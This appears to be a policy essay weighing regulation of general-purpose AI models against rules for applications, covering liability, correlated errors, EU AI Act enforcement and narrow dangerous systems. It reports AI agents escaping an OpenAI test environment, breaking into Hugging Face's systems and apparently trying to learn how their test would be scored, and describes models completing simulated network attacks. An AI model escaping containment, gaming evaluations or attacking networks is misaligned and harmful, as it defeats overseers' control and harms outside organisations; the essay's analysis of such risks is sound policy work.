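which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.5 per cent. A hospital that discharges 40,000 patients a year could therefore still see as many as 200 serious misses a year without the test result being very surprising.

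A narrow tool would have the same statistical limit, but its maker could keep the tested version unchanged. Here, the model company replaces its model six months later, and the tool starts to miss medicines that doctors recorded under old brand names. A pharmacist notices and tells the firm.

| | Can examine | Can change | Duties if the law covers only fixed-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Training data, the model's weights, complaints from all its customers | The model | None for this tool |
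| Software firm | Its own instructions, test results and the tool's output | Instructions, filters, choice of model | Safety, testing and documentation |
| Hospital | Patients' records and the warnings that staff receive | How staff use the tool, and whether to keep it | Following the instructions and supervising use |

The firm can add a list of brand names to its instructions, return to the old model while it remains available, or switch to a competitor and repeat its tests. It can't find out what changed in the model, or whether the change has caused other faults that no pharmacist has noticed yet.

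If a patient is injured, it may also be hard to hold the company that made the model responsible. Wang and colleagues explain that legal liability usually requires harm to be foreseeable, and that courts are reluctant to blame makers of general tools with many lawful uses. For example, people don't generally sue a telephone company because criminals planned a robbery by phone. In American product law, the component-parts doctrine also generally protects the supplier of a part unless the part itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product.

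Wang and colleagues argue that this doctrine suits AI badly because it assumes the part remains separate from the finished product. Once a company has fine-tuned a model, for example, a court may have to work out which behaviour came from the original training and which from the later changes. The drug tool would be an easier case because the firm hasn't altered the model. An expert with access to both the old and new versions could run the same notes through each and compare the warnings, but the model company may have withdrawn the old one.

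The strongest objection is that manufacturers routinely depend on parts they can't inspect or redesign. A company that makes infusion pumps doesn't design the microchips inside them. It tests the pump, buys from a reputable supplier, and signs a contract that sets out who pays if a chip fails. Product liability law often lets an injured person sue any company in the supply chain, and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

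This is a good objection, but a chip comes with a specification that the buyer can check, while nobody can write a complete specification of how a language model will read medical notes. Wang and colleagues also note that a few model providers have great market power, so a firm with 12 employees is unlikely to negotiate favourable terms. If the provider is in another country, the firm may also struggle to enforce the terms.

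Downstream firms can't change most rented models, but they can retrain open ones, although they may know little about the original training data. Even with a rented model, a firm controls much of what makes its product safe. Duties on downstream firms are misplaced mainly when only the model company can find or repair the fault.

### Abilities that nobody tested for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure whether AI can attack one without human help. A complete attack takes 32 steps. In a March 2026 paper, its researchers compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. The best single attempt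 completed 22 of the 32 steps.

The next month, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

A software firm could have built the hospital tool on any of these models. Testing the tool on its 600 records would have revealed nothing about attacks on networks, and neither would testing a CV-screening tool or a homework helper built on the same model. Each firm would have tested its own product properly, but no one would have checked the shared model for its most dangerous ability.

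It is less clear that this ability was unintended. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for such attacks, and that the ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders can't easily check this, and it wouldn't be surprising if a model trained to find bugs in software could also exploit them. But the argument holds as long as the makers of *applications* neither wanted the ability nor tested for it.

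Wang and colleagues doubt that testing the model will solve the problem, because these tests lack the clear target, bounded scope and reproducible results of tests for narrow tools. Evaluators measure abilities such as reasoning with invented scenarios, often using multiple-choice questions. The scores may be a poor guide to how well the model does a real job, and a different prompt or some fine-tuning can change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also warn of the "framing trap" of judging a technology apart from the organisation that uses it. For this reason they criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm.

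The network test has some of these weaknesses. The simulated company had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a score of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean the model would succeed against three banks in ten. The result also depended on how much computation the testers paid for, so a regulator with a small budget could underestimate a model. And the ability to attack a network may not matter in the hospital, where the tool can only read notes and write warnings.

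Still, these are reasons not to rely on model tests alone, and they don't help someone testing applications discover that the underlying model can take over a network. The claim about untested abilities is the strongest of the five, because other customers may give the model internet access and a goal, whatever the hospital does.

This evidence doesn't prove that testing has to be compulsory, since the British institute tests models through voluntary agreements. But voluntary access can fail when a government needs it. The EU had to wait months to test Mythos because of American export-control orders, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official told the news agency AFP, the newspaper's source, that the same problem could arise again.

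### One model in many products

When Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, they warned about homogenisation, meaning that many products come to depend on the same few models. They noted that an improvement to one model can improve every product that uses it, but that those products also inherit the model's defects.

The effect is easy to miss when a regulator tests one product at a time. Suppose three employers each use a CV-screening tool that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the share of qualified applicants whom all three reject is

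0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8 per cent. If all three tools use the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, the share is 20 per cent. The average applicant gets 0.6 wrongful rejections in both cases, and each tool has the same error rate when an auditor tests it. But in the second case, one qualified applicant in five can't get an interview anywhere.

In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and other researchers proposed measuring this as

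*H* = P(all systems fail a person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₙ*),

where *f*₁ to *fₙ* are the failure rates of the individual systems. *H* is 1 if the failures are independent, and 25 in the example of three identical tools. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. The results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed, and depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task.

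Later studies found the pattern in commercial products and in language models. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial services for tasks such as recognising speech and judging whether a text was positive or negative. All the services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Improvements to one service rarely helped the people whom all the services had failed. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

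These results suggest that the problem is broader and less specific to general-purpose AI. The services Toups and colleagues studied were mostly narrow tools, and a single popular one can affect thousands of employers. Kim's results suggest that using several suppliers helps less than one might hope.

One objection is that a shared fault can be easier to fix. If 500 products use the same model hosted by its provider, the provider can correct them all at once, whereas separate models would each need their own correction. This works only if the provider learns of the fault and the correction doesn't cause new ones. It doesn't work for copies of an open model that companies run on their own computers, since the original developer can't update them.

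The claim is too strong in its usual form, because adapting a model can remove some faults or hide them. But good evidence supports the weaker claim that errors tend to recur across products, and that testing each product separately won't show how many people are failed by all of them.

### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its AI agents when some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the agents used two OpenAI models and that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would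 score them. Early accounts had described a single agent trying to cheat in its test.

OpenAI had not supplied the agents to a hospital, employer or any other customer, so a law about products with a stated use would have had no product to classify.

The incident led to a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to testing. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reported in September that four members of the European Parliament, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, had called for a new law on AI liability. They argued that existing rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission rejected this in October. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any provider whose loss of control affects the EU's internal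 market. At a summit in Dublin that month, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said the Act was sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

Both sides can cite the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it doesn't seem to cover an escape. On the other side, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

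The answer may depend on which model was involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had duties for it that a further test wouldn't have suspended.

The Commission's position is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Andrš (2026) nevertheless concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume an unreleased model is outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals supports this, since it exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. No court has decided the question yet. The scientific advisers whom Jahangir mentions have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop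 for internal use.

Even if the Commission is right, Regnier's condition applies to a provider that has already lost control. That may be enough to punish a company after an incident, but to prevent one, the authorities need to know what the company is testing and how it contains its agents. The Commission has begun to ask, and according to Uuk, its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

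Computer-crime laws usually require a person to have intended the intrusion, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't. This weakens the more basic objection that the incident doesn't require any AI-specific law because breaking into computers is already illegal. The incident shows that harm can occur without an application, but it is still uncertain whether current EU law has a gap here.

### Guidance for narrow tools in police work

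Some rules formally cover general-purpose models but recommend safeguards that only work for narrow ones. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that British police forces are subject to such rules.

Police guidance on AI usually covers accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Relins and Birks explain that these issues are manageable for a tool that, for example, estimates whether a person will reoffend, because building the tool already involves much of the safety work, such as defining the task and measuring errors. Developers can also test which facts influenced a score and specify where the tool's role ends and an officer's decision begins.

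An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a witness statement skips all of this. The summary might mislead by leaving out an important doubt, even if every sentence in it is true. If asked to explain the summary, the chatbot will write a fluent explanation that may have little to do with how it produced it. Adding another use takes only another prompt, so new uses can appear faster than anyone can check them. Relins and Birks call this a "structural inversion", because safety testing becomes optional instead of a necessary part of development.

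They also warn that products built on general-purpose models can look narrow. If a supplier puts such a model inside a police tool with one button and a specialised name, the tool will still have the model's biases and its tendency to produce convincing mistakes.

The claim that accuracy can't be measured when outputs are unbounded seems too general. A police force can restrict a model's outputs, for example by having it sort reports into urgent and non-urgent, and then measure errors as usual. AlMarri and colleagues took the same approach with Gemma-2-9B's loan predictions. Measuring the accuracy of free-form summaries is much harder, although experienced officers could grade a sample and record how often they disagreed.

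The paper is also a preprint that reasons from other research. It doesn't measure errors or injustices in any police force, so it gives a plausible account of how the guidance could fail but no evidence of how often it does. Relins and Birks recommend that guidance distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI and that forces prefer the simplest technology that can do the job. They also want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until a national body has produced better evidence.

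### Evaluators, staff and powers that arrived late

Regulators who concentrate on fixed-purpose systems may also be unprepared for general-purpose models. They need people who can test such models, legal powers to demand access, and enough experience to know what to ask for. The EU had few of these when the first duties for model providers began in August 2025.

Sources disagree slightly about the AI Office's size. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan put the model evaluation unit at 36 people, and AFP put the whole office at about 125 in October. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and that they should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but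 these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The safety unit also had trouble recruiting and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It received its enforcement powers seven months after its new head was appointed.

Other parts of the system are equally new. The independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At about that time, the Office was still looking for experts to advise it on embedded evaluations of the most capable models, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. In an embedded evaluation, outside testers work inside the company that develops the model.

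Legislators' early focus on fixed-purpose systems may explain only part of the delay. The Commission might have begun hiring earlier if the 2021 proposal had included general-purpose models, but the EU is also late with the rules it has been planning since 2021. By November 2026, 16 of the 27 member states had missed an August 2025 deadline to appoint a national authority for the AI Act, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. Six had appointed none, and ten had made only provisional choices. National authorities enforce most of the rules for fixed-purpose systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards weren't ready.

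The early focus on fixed-purpose systems probably explains some of the delay, but slow recruitment and slow national governments also contributed. More staff might not be enough. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a general AI law, and the institute was testing models well before the EU could demand access to one. A government can therefore build expertise before it settles on rules, although British testers still depend on the companies' cooperation.

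### What liability and sector law could repair

Liability law can address some of these losses without rules for models. In the hospital example, the patient mainly needs compensation, which liability law can provide. It can also let the software firm recover the cost from the model company when the model is at fault.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and defended that decision in October 2026 (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies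 clash over AI liability rules*).

Companies had complained that the directive would add more red tape. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Zenner, who advises Voss, replies that clear rules would help companies because insurers can price predictable risks. Zenner also thinks developers are usually best placed to manage the overall risk and should share the liability for it.

The EU has a partial substitute in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component. The injured patient could therefore sue the software firm, and possibly the model company, without proving that either was careless. But a European Parliament study from July 2025 found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a special strict liability regime,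 according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*.

The new directive would do little for Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. Legislators could fill this gap by making whoever runs autonomous agents pay for any damage the agents do to outsiders, including during tests. American courts already apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives, and the rule would not require a definition of a general-purpose model.

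Sector regulators could deal with some of the risk from shared models. Since January 2025, EU financial supervisors have had powers to oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. Health authorities could record which model each medical device uses, so that a fault reported in one hospital prompts checks in the others. Police and hospital regulators could set their own tests for products that contain general-purpose models.

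Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident would cost €500 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, its expected cost is €500 million. A company that would go bankrupt after paying €100 billion has an expected loss of only €100 million, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

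Liability also does little about dangerous abilities that no one has used yet. No victim can bring a claim until somebody uses a model to attack a network. Afterwards, the developer can argue that a criminal caused the harm by misusing a general tool. A government that wants to know about the ability beforehand has to arrange for someone to test the model itself. A hospital regulator has no reason to check whether the model in a drug-safety tool can take over a company's network, and neither do bank or aircraft regulators.

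## The case for keeping attention on applications

Many people who accept that rules for fixed-purpose systems leave gaps still want governments to focus on what people do with AI. They argue that harm depends on use, that worry about future AI draws attention away from people harmed by existing software, and that narrow systems can be dangerous too. Some also think developers should build narrow systems instead of general-purpose ones.

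### Rules that follow use and effect

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally choose their targets by the applications and consequences of AI, whatever technology produces them, and use technical properties such as training compute only as a last resort. They also recommend that regulators look at every step that leads to a harm, because AI may be only one of those steps and others may be easier to control.

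Wang and colleagues support the first recommendation with a comparison from farming. They say that strict EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA technology led seed producers to turn to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. The method can also give crops commercially useful traits, and its risks to food safety and the environment may be as great or greater. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they comply with the text of a rule while defeating its aim.

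Breeders were using radiation to mutate plants decades before the EU's first law on genetically modified organisms in 1990, and legislators deliberately exempted the older methods because of their long record of use. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption doesn't cover newer forms of mutagenesis, such as gene editing. So not every company that used mutagenesis was trying to avoid the law. Still, the rules for two plants with the same trait can differ greatly because of how breeders produced them, which is hard to justify if the aim is to protect people who eat the plants.

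AI developers can stay below a compute threshold by, for example, distilling a small model from a large one. Wang and colleagues warn that a threshold could also catch harmless systems, such as climate models. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the Commission's test for general-purpose models also considers what kind of output a model produces. Rules based on purpose have loopholes too, since a supplier can disclaim a use that it knows its customers intend.

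Wang and colleagues would allow regulators to use a technical criterion if three conditions hold:

1. Rules based on use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it might do.

They illustrate the first condition with nuclear power. A meltdown does such lasting damage that penalties afterwards aren't enough, so the law controls access to nuclear material and sets safety procedures for each plant. For the second, they suggest requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people. Four months after their paper appeared, the EU adopted a similar rule in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It requires adequate safeguards, but its ban is not meant to stop providers from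 developing the technical ability to generate images. For the third, they cite the American states and cities that have banned some uses of facial recognition. Supporters of these bans think the danger of those uses clearly exceeds the benefit.

A compute threshold for bias in hiring would fail the first condition, because anti-discrimination law already applies to employers whatever software they use. Help with biological weapons is a much better candidate for a threshold. Wang and colleagues list it, along with loss of control over advanced AI, among the catastrophic harms that might need technical rules in advance. They therefore disagree with supporters of model rules less than their first recommendation suggests, since both sides accept such rules for some risks and differ over how many risks qualify.

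Telephone banking illustrates the third recommendation. Suppose a bank lets customers transfer money by phone if a clerk recognises their voice. The bank first identifies what currently prevents fraud, including the difficulty of imitating a particular person's voice. It then works out how much its security depends on that difficulty, and finally asks whether AI removes it. Voice-cloning software does, so the bank starts calling customers back on a registered number. This protects customers from every voice-cloning model, including those that developers in other countries release without safeguards.

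Wang and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons. Existing controls rely heavily on physical obstacles, such as the need for materials, equipment and a laboratory. If AI makes knowledge easier to obtain but leaves most of these obstacles in place, it would make sense to strengthen the screening of orders for biological materials and the licensing of people who handle them. But AI could also weaken these controls, for instance by finding substitutes for restricted materials, so regulators can't assume the physical obstacles will last.

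In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar conclusions by comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products, which depends on how quickly people and organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to rearrange buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

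Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time somebody has usually recognised the infection. Hospitals had to compare the tool's warnings with what happened to their patients to find this fault, because measuring the model's size could not have revealed it.

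Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user will send it to customers or fraud victims, but the email provider can see that the same message has gone to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank website. They recommend policies that make society more resilient, such as better cybersecurity and incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because they think this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

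Regulating AI by application works well when someone can identify the use or the victim in advance, as bank regulators can with fraud and hospital regulators can with sepsis. It works less well for a model that can break into almost any organisation's network, or for agents that escape from a developer's own test.

Slow adoption also affects defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that tools for finding software faults have generally helped defenders, who can repair the faults before anyone exploits them. But a hospital that takes ten years to replace its scanners will also be slow to repair their software, while a criminal group can use new tools without procurement or safety approval. If organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, early warning of what a new model can do is more valuable, and that warning has to come from testing the model.

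Even a rule about how AI is used can rest on assumptions about the technology. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 New Mexico bill that covered systems producing content as well as decisions, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the 21 facts that its loan model uses, but a company whose language model has drafted a letter can't produce a comparable list.

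General assistants are a further difficulty, because one person might ask the same assistant about medicine, a lease and a divorce on the same day. EU legislators have partly given up dividing such products among authorities. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the AI Office also has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group provides both, with exceptions that include some areas with their own specialist supervisors. The duties for these systems still depend on how they are used, but the authority that supervises the model will often enforce those duties.

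### Whether advanced AI crowds out present harms

A second argument starts from the limited time of ministers, journalists and voters. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editorial as a prominent example of this view. The view is a later version of the complaint that discussion of superintelligence in the 2010s distracted people from discrimination by existing software.

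*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that people who treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable shift governance towards speculative risks and away from current ones. The paper compares three manifesto-style texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the danger of extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster development, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute on technology and marginalised communities. A close reading of these texts can show what their writers assume, but it can't establish that any government changed its priorities because of them. The paper also credits scholars of present harms with influencing the EU AI Act, which suggests that those scholars weren't being ignored.

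Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. The researchers showed them news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its possible benefits, then measured their concern about different risks. They had registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

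Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, cautiously concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants could give both risks the highest score, while a legislative committee with one free week left has to choose between bills. The participants also read a few headlines in one sitting, while a minister may hear from the same advisers for years. A closer test would give officials a fixed budget or a limited number of hearings to allocate, and measure what they cut after a briefing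 on catastrophic risk.

Other research suggests that dramatic warnings don't dominate public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when messages described closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. They write that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. Their paper is partly advice to campaigners, and people's responses to messages may not predict what they later do.

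There is less evidence about policymakers. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for AI committees in all 50 American states, found 31, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. They scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in different sectors. The committees consistently emphasised benefits more than risks, and tended to describe risks briefly and vaguely. This suggests that the hope of economic gain may take more attention from present harms than fear of extinction does, but the study didn't track how attention changed over time, so present and future risks may still compete for it.

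The EU seems at first to offer a clear real-world example. In 2026, it postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses of AI as its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable.

| Rules in the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
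| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, except December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Job applicants must therefore wait another 16 months for protection from bad CV-screening tools. People who think concern about powerful models has displaced concern about ordinary software could reasonably cite this table as evidence.

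The European Union's official explanation, given in the recitals, is instead that technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were appointed late, which made the original date costly and hard to meet. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who insisted when she presented the plan that it was "not about backing down from the rules". The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who considered the first deadline practically impossible to meet.

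The Commission's original proposal is consistent with this account. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. For regulated products, the rules would have applied 12 months after confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but also give them the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

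The Commission also openly wanted to make European companies more competitive by reducing regulation, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission estimated that the changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of this, less than the €222.75 million from relaxing a duty to train staff about AI. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

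Telecommunications companies wanted an even longer delay, while the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups which found that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. None of this involves fear of superintelligence, so if anything displaced the interests of job applicants, it was more likely concern about costs.

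General-purpose models also lacked harmonised standards, and the EU dealt with this by having experts write a code of practice. It could have tried something similar for recruitment tools. But the Commission enforces the model rules itself against a fairly small number of companies, whereas the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and apply to many thousands of products. Legislators also protected some rules for applications. The Commission had proposed ending the requirement that companies register systems they exempt from the high-risk category, but the final law keeps a simplified form of registration.

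The delay may do lasting damage, whatever its cause. The high-risk rules mostly don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they took effect, unless its design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling others of the same design. Companies therefore have a reason to release risky tools early and then avoid significant improvements to their design.

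Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed those demands without changing them. The National Law Review also tells companies that their underlying obligations are the same. On balance, the Omnibus shows that rules for applications can be postponed when they are expensive and hard to administer, but it doesn't show that attention to advanced AI was responsible.

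### Narrow systems that are dangerous

A system doesn't need many abilities to do great harm. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American financial firm, placed millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The software could only trade, but it did so quickly and with direct access to the market. Most of the false accusations and discrimination by automated systems documented in the 2010s also involved narrow tools.

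Specialised biological models raise a different concern. A model that predicts how proteins or genes behave can help researchers design vaccines and medicines, but some of the same knowledge could help a hostile group make a disease or toxin more dangerous. The same problem exists in chemistry, where Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), who worked in drug discovery, reported that their specialised software could propose highly toxic molecules as well as medicines. They made none of the toxic molecules, and a design on a computer is still a long way from a weapon. But the software could do this despite being narrow, and a rule for general-purpose AI would probably not have covered it.

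Some developers take precautions. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. But the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that only about 3 per cent of more than 350 biological models had any safeguards, although many of the others were probably harmless enough not to need them.

Britain has recognised the problem in its official vocabulary. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments defined frontier AI as both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow AI that could cause harm and matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the time. In February 2024 the British government named this second group "highly capable narrow AI" and listed it alongside highly capable general-purpose AI and AI agents. It described such systems as foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally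 within one field such as biology, and often do so better than people. The category has no legal force, but it prevents officials from treating a short list of abilities as evidence of low risk.

Breadth shouldn't be the only test, because some narrow models are dangerous, but that doesn't justify returning to rules based on intended purpose. The purpose of a biological model is usually medical or scientific research, which nobody would forbid. The EU AI Act even exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Legislators worried about these models would do better to base rules on what a model can do in a dangerous field, and to apply the same safety duties to a specialised model and a chatbot that provide the same dangerous help.

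President Biden's executive order moved in this direction with its lower compute threshold for biological models, although compute is only a rough guide to danger. A direct test would measure how much a model improves an expert's or a novice's performance on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Such tests are expensive, and governments can't publish all the details without helping the people they want to stop. Governments also have to define the dangerous fields in advance, so they can miss a threat that nobody has thought of.

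A system's breadth still affects how dangerous it is. A specialised biological model may be useful only to someone who already knows how to choose it, operate it and interpret its results. A general-purpose assistant can explain unfamiliar software to a beginner, so the two together may be more dangerous than either alone. An assessment that covers only one of them could miss this.

### Building narrow systems on purpose

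If narrow systems are easier to test and control, developers could build more of them and fewer general ones. Three proposals recommend something like this, for quite different reasons.

The engineer Eric Drexler made his case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought very advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent with its own long-term goals that many people imagined. A translation service could be better than any human translator without having any plans for the world. Other services would develop new ones on request, so the collection could eventually do almost anything.

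The system Drexler described resembles a voice assistant with a separate program for each task, except that AI would do most of the work of building new programs. Each component would be narrow, but together they would cover an extremely broad range of tasks. People could still inspect the components, compare competing versions and decide which ones to connect. Drexler acknowledged that people could misuse such services or build dangerous agents out of them.

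In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers make products safe by specifying what a product is for and the conditions in which it should work, then testing it under those conditions. They argue that nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. They urge researchers to stop trying to build AGI and work on well-defined tasks for which safety procedures are possible. Much of their paper concerns the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, which they trace partly to the eugenics movement, but their point about testing doesn't depend on that history.

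The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a third proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is much more worried about extinction than Gebru and Torres, who regard such fears as part of the problem, but like them he wants companies to stop trying to build AGI. He is concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-structure model has high intelligence in one field but little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled at one task, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre thinks people can keep control of powerful tools like these, but not of systems that are strong in all three respects.

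His "tool AI" can therefore include a general-purpose model, provided it waits for instructions and a person decides what to do with its answers. Gebru and Torres, by contrast, see the range of tasks itself as the problem.

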